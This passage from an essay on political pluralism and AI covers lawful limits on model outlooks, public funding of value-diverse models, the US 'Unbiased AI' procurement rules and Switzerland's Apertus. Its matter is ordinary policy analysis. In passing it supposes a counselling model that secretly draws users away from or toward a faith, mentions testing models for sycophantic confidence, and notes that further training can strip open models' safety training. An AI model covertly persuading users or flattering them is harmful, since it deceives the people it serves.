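Some restrictions apply to a model whatever views it expresses about how to live. Laukkonen and colleagues include help with biological weapons, malware and fraud among the hazards that safety training addresses. A ban on such help would apply equally to a pacifist's model and a nationalist's. It could easily meet Galston's conditions for restricting a liberty, if the threat is real and the rule is no broader than necessary. Restrictions that require a model to promote certain views, or forbid it to express others, depend on its outlook and are much harder to justify.

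Laukkonen and colleagues report that Chinese law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party, citing government measures from 2021 and 2023. Researchers have built sets of rules and tests to help developers comply. A school system run this way would teach every child a worldview chosen by the state. On Galston's theory, China would have to show that each forbidden opinion posed a real threat, and an official ranking of values would not be enough evidence.

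Kazeev and Phan also distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require speech. Europe's "right to be forgotten", for example, can require a company to leave out information about a person. They think developers should comply as narrowly as the law allows and, where legal, tell users that something is missing. If a law requires a model to assert something its developer thinks is false, the developer can only obey or leave the market. Kazeev and Phan note that developers have done both. Galston's objection to the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette* would count against laws that require speech.

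Kazeev and Phan describe the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as concerned with safety, rights, transparency, accountability and reducing risk, and they deny that it obliges developers to reproduce their users' opinions. A law that protects rights is not entirely neutral, since a rule against discrimination restricts some outlooks more than others. But such a law restricts what a system does to people, and a traditionalist can obey it without renouncing his beliefs.

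Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from restrictions based on the views they express. They cite the Supreme Court's 2024 *NetChoice* decision, which treated companies' choices about moderating content as protected speech. That case concerned social media platforms, so it does not settle whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. If they do, a federal law requiring private models to be politically neutral would face serious constitutional objections, as would one requiring them to be conservative or progressive. The government is in a different position when it buys models for its own offices, because it is choosing a product rather than regulating everyone else's.

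Persuasion is hard to classify as either a danger or a matter of outlook. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Most people would welcome that result, but a state that banned only the persuasion it disliked would be restricting outlooks in the name of safety. One test of a law against persuasion is whether it would still apply if the views were reversed. If it forbids an atheist charity to offer a counselling model that secretly draws believers away from their faith, it should also forbid a church to offer one that secretly converts unbelievers.

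Disclosure would restrict liberty less than a ban. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that describes a model's leanings on several dimensions and where those leanings came from, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They concede that a biased model can influence even people who know about the bias. So can a sermon or a party newspaper, and an adult who knowingly chooses one does not lose her liberty when it persuades her. A seven-year-old cannot use a label to make that choice, so for children's models the state would have to inspect the content, as it does with schools.

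## Should public money support AI models with different values?

Allowing AI models with pacifist or Catholic values does not commit a state to funding them. Pluralists justify funding diverse schools with the burden argument, which holds that the law requires parents to educate their children, but taxes pay for one kind of school, so families who cannot accept that kind must pay for another themselves. Whether this argument extends to AI models depends mostly on who chooses the model and whether people can refuse it.

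### When adults choose for themselves

The first premise is that the law compels people to use the service. No law requires adults to use an AI model, so the premise fails for most uses of AI, as it does for a city swimming pool.

The second premise, that taxes pay for one outlook, holds only where a government funds a model for the public, as Switzerland does. The third premise is also weaker for AI models than for schools. Unlike a child in a Hawkins County reading lesson, an adult can ask a model to summarise a lease and ignore its opinions, so few adults could say that their conscience forbids them to use it at all. The Hindu widow might be an exception, if she thought that a model's constant appeals to her own preferences were weakening her sense of duty.

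Even she would not have to pay much to avoid it. If a model that suits her costs $20 a month, she would pay $240 a year, or 0.4% of a $60,000 income, compared with the 30% that the Muslim couple paid in school fees from the same income.

The argument would be stronger if people could hardly live without a model and alternatives were expensive. Suppose employers and banks expected everyone to have an assistant, one company supplied nearly all of them, and a model with a different outlook cost $6,000 a year. The widow would then have to spend a tenth of her income to get one. But a private company would cause most of that burden, and the school argument is about burdens the state imposes. The obvious remedies would be competition law, subsidies for poor users, or a rule requiring the company to let customers steer its model. A government would need to fund models with different outlooks only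 if these remedies failed, or if its own policies had made the company dominant.

### When the state chooses the model

The case for publicly funding AI models with different values is clearest in schools. If a public school teaches reading through an AI tutor, pupils must use the tutor because they must attend the school, and every premise of the burden argument applies again. The pacifist parents' complaint about a single careers lesson would extend to a tutor that talks to their child every day.

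AI might also make the complaint easier to satisfy. A sect with two children cannot fill a school, but those children could use a different AI tutor in the same classroom as everyone else. This would cost much less than a separate school and keep children of different faiths together. However, pupils with different tutors would no longer read and discuss the same stories. Gutmann and Macedo, who defend the common school, want pupils to learn together in this way as well as attend the same school.

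A benefit office is different. An unemployed man cannot take his claim elsewhere, so he has a real grievance if the office's model treats a job in an arms factory as just a matter of preference. But two claimants with the same facts should get the same decision, and they might not if each could choose a model with his own values. The office should keep its model to the rules and let people who object deal with an official. This applies even more strongly to courts. A litigant cannot choose a judge by creed, and a court that offered Catholic and secular models to draft its rulings would be applying two different laws. Because people are compelled to deal with both institutions, they have a strong claim against a model that moralises, but this does not entitle them to one that shares their morals.

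### The American rules on federal purchases

The United States has set conditions on the values of the AI models its government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

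The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In it, Trump complains that one model changed the race or sex of historical figures, and that another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but would celebrate those of other races. People of any party could object to both. But he also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Whether these exist, and how much they explain, are partly factual questions. A developer who made a model avoid these concepts to keep it neutral could violate the principle of truth-seeking.

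The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), restated the neutrality principle in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* without the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance reads more like rules for any high-risk contract. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, or about tests that compare a model's answers to matched political questions. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and his memorandum lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

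The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has since removed most of the neutrality wording from its standard clause, effective 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately, but the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content". The Defense Department, by contrast, kept both principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, its contractors may get 15 business days to respond when notified that an answer seems to violate them.

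None of this burdens citizens much as long as officials use the models for office work. Vought thinks neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Neutrality matters more when the public has to deal with a model, and he suggests that agencies may then need extra documents from vendors.

The best part of the White House order is its disclosure option, which lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for instance by publishing its system prompt or specification. An openly Catholic model could qualify on a generous reading, but not on a stricter one, because the order also demands "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Either way, the government is applying one standard to every model it buys rather than setting out to support models with different values.

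### What Switzerland paid for

Switzerland's Apertus is a better example of public support, because anyone may use it. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports an initial investment in the wider program of more than 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI-training processor), plus 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' governing domain.

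The developers published the model in September 2025 in two sizes, along with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus* that they aimed to respect the wishes of people who own the training data and to serve languages that other models neglect. They trained the model on text in 1,811 languages, including Romansh, and about 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

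Apertus also has official values. Its team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles for controversial questions, drawing on constitutional traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the answers with high scores.

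The team asked 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those with an opinion, an average of 97.3% agreed with each article. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the survey is weak evidence for that. Hardly anyone in any country would reject articles on clear answers and preventing harm. When residents ranked the articles by importance, collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss, came near the bottom. The survey also asked about general principles rather than answers to disputed questions, where a pacifist and an army officer would be more likely to disagree.

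Public AI runs Apertus for international users, and its announcement, *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), describes the model as "Built with Swiss values in mind" and lists transparency, many languages and public service. These values are mostly about how to build a model. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with EPFL's Martin Jaggi, gives independence as the reason for having a Swiss model. He told a conference in Zurich that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* mentions that Anthropic blocked Claude in June because of American export controls.

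Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also handle images and audio. Version 2.0 is in training for release in 2027. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its ability to compete. More than a hundred models are now based on Apertus, including one by Singapore's SEA-LION project, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages.

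Governments may have good reasons to fund AI models that serve a neglected language or secure the supply of AI, but these reasons are separate from the argument for funding models with different values. The European Court of Human Rights treated language separately from conviction in the *Belgian Linguistic* case, and a Romansh-speaking atheist and a Romansh-speaking Catholic can want the same vocabulary. When Switzerland addressed values, it wrote one charter for everybody. Apertus is therefore more like a well-run common school than the Dutch school system, except that its developers let anyone download and change it.

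### Grants, vouchers and a shared base

A government that did want to support different values could pay groups, pay users, or pay for a model that groups adapt.

| Design | Who decides which models exist? | What must officials decide? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to qualifying groups | Groups that win grants | Which groups qualify and how much each gets | Officials may favour groups they know |
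| Vouchers for users | Companies and groups that expect enough customers | Which models people may spend vouchers on | Small communities may attract no supplier |
| Shared public base model | Any group able to adapt it | What goes into the base | The base has leanings of its own |

Public grants for AI models resemble Dutch school funding. A process for awarding them already exists. The Swiss AI Initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call for large projects, according to Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. But that call supported research, and a panel that judges research proposals has no obvious way to compare a Sikh model with a humanist one.

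Vouchers leave that comparison to users. They work well when many suppliers already exist, but most people would probably spend them on the models they use now. The public would then pay large companies for subscriptions that people would have bought anyway, much as universal school vouchers pay fees for families who already use private schools.

A shared base comes closest to Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal for community customization and "many legitimate centers of oversight". Apertus shows that part of this is practical. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the canton of Ticino uses a version adapted for its own translation work. Petersen reports that a separate organisation, Current AI, has built a chatbot on Apertus that EPFL does not operate. Apertus's developers also published the version from before they trained it on the charter,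 so a community that rejects the charter can build on that version.

But any base model reflects choices about its training text. The Apertus team removed toxic material, which required deciding what counted as toxic. They also left out websites whose owners had blocked AI companies' crawlers. If a religious publisher had blocked those crawlers, most of the training text about its tradition would come from outsiders. Communities would therefore need a say in what goes into the base model, as well as the right to adapt it.

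### What each design would cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main training run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and downtime. If a GPU hour cost 2 francs, the run would have cost 12 million francs. If a community needed 1% as many hours, or 60,000, to adapt the finished model, that would cost 120,000 francs. The hourly price and the 1% figure are invented, and the totals exclude salaries.

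With twenty communities:

- Training a separate model for each would cost 20 × 12 million = 240 million francs.
- Training one base and adapting it twenty times would cost 12 million + (20 × 120,000) = 14.4 million francs.
- The same 14.4 million francs would buy 60,000 people a voucher worth 240 francs for one year.

The advantage of sharing a base does not depend much on the invented figures. If training takes T hours, adaptation takes A, and there are n communities, a shared base is cheaper whenever

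T + nA < nT, or A < T(n − 1)/n.

For twenty communities and a training run of 6 million computing hours, adapting a shared base model would take less computing than training twenty separate models as long as each adaptation took under 5.7 million hours, or 95% of a training run.

Adapting a model once is only part of the expense. Public AI set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours to support Apertus, nearly twice what the example allows for adapting it. Each community also has to adapt its model again when a new base model comes out, or fall behind, and Apertus went from its first version to 1.5 in under a year.

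Low costs make public funding more affordable but less necessary. If a Catholic diocese can adapt a free model for 120,000 francs, it may be able to raise the money from its members. A small refugee community may not be able to, so a government could reasonably limit grants to groups that cannot pay, as Mill wanted to do with help for school fees.

### The taxpayer who objects

An atheist may not want their taxes to fund a model that tells people to pray. Pluralists answer this kind of objection to schools by saying that any school the state funds will offend somebody. That reply is much weaker for AI models, because a state can fund none of them and leave adults to choose their own.

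A better reply is to share a base model. Taxpayers would pay for its ability to translate, calculate and explain a tax form, and each community would pay to add its own values. In the example, the public would spend 12 million francs and each community 120,000. A religious school cannot easily divide its budget this way. The division is imperfect for models too, because the base model has some values before anyone adapts it, but the atheist would no longer pay for anyone's prayers. If a public school requires an AI tutor, the state has already decided to fund at least one outlook, so the original pluralist reply works again.

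### Officials who choose the outlooks

Someone has to decide which AI models qualify for public money, and vague rules let officials exclude views they dislike. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wonders what "unsolicited ideological content" means in the GSA clause. She worries that officials could use the label "ideological" as a reason to refuse to do business with a company.

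Categories can exclude people even when officials mean well. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project that asked community groups what makes a public space inclusive. They suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and the researchers turned people's judgments into training data by majority vote. The resulting model did better in tests, but many people had answered that neither of two images was preferable, and those answers did not fit a method based on picking one. A ministry that funded one Christian, one Muslim and one secular model would have the same problem, since a Quaker and a military chaplain, who may disagree about war, would have to share the Christian model. Mushkani wants the people affected to be able to challenge the categories as well as the model's answers.

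The best reply is to let groups define their own outlooks and to judge their models by tests that depend little on outlook. Kazeev and Phan suggest using forecasting scores to measure accuracy, and asking a question in several hostile wordings to see whether a model's stated confidence follows its own estimates or the user's approval. They admit that such tests have limits. Advice about education, for example, might be scored by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and the choice of measure depends on values. So a funding body should test what a model states as fact and ask for evidence that enough people want the model, but it should not interfere with the model's advice about how to live. If it refuses a group, it should give reasons and allow an appeal.

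### Money that changes the model

Public money can also make models more alike, as Glenn and De Groof fear it does to schools. A company that wants government contracts may change the product it sells to everyone. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics says procurement can put "significant downstream pressure" on design, especially at smaller firms that depend more on government buyers.

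In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause under which a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its maker's own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. A Quaker group whose model would not help plan an air strike could not have accepted that term. GSA revised the clause after public comment, but a later administration could write one like the original draft.

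The 2025 order also makes a vendor pay to remove its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules. The final GSA clause caps this charge at 25% of the affected purchase order, so a small group would risk up to $100,000 on a $400,000 purchase order. A charity might drop a contested teaching to avoid a charge that a rich company can treat as a business expense.

Legislators can reduce the pressure by writing every condition into law, limiting conditions to facts and safety, and guaranteeing the money for several years. Open models offer further protection. A religious school that loses its subsidy may have to close, but a community that has downloaded and adapted an open model can keep using it for as long as it can pay for the computing. A shared base is therefore the safest of the three designs for a group that distrusts the government.

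The same openness makes the state's conditions harder to enforce. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that anyone can undo an open model's safety training by training it further, so an adapted model may be unsafe even if the original was safe. A government that funds adapted models would have to test each one, and test it again after every major change, just as it would inspect a school that had replaced its teachers.
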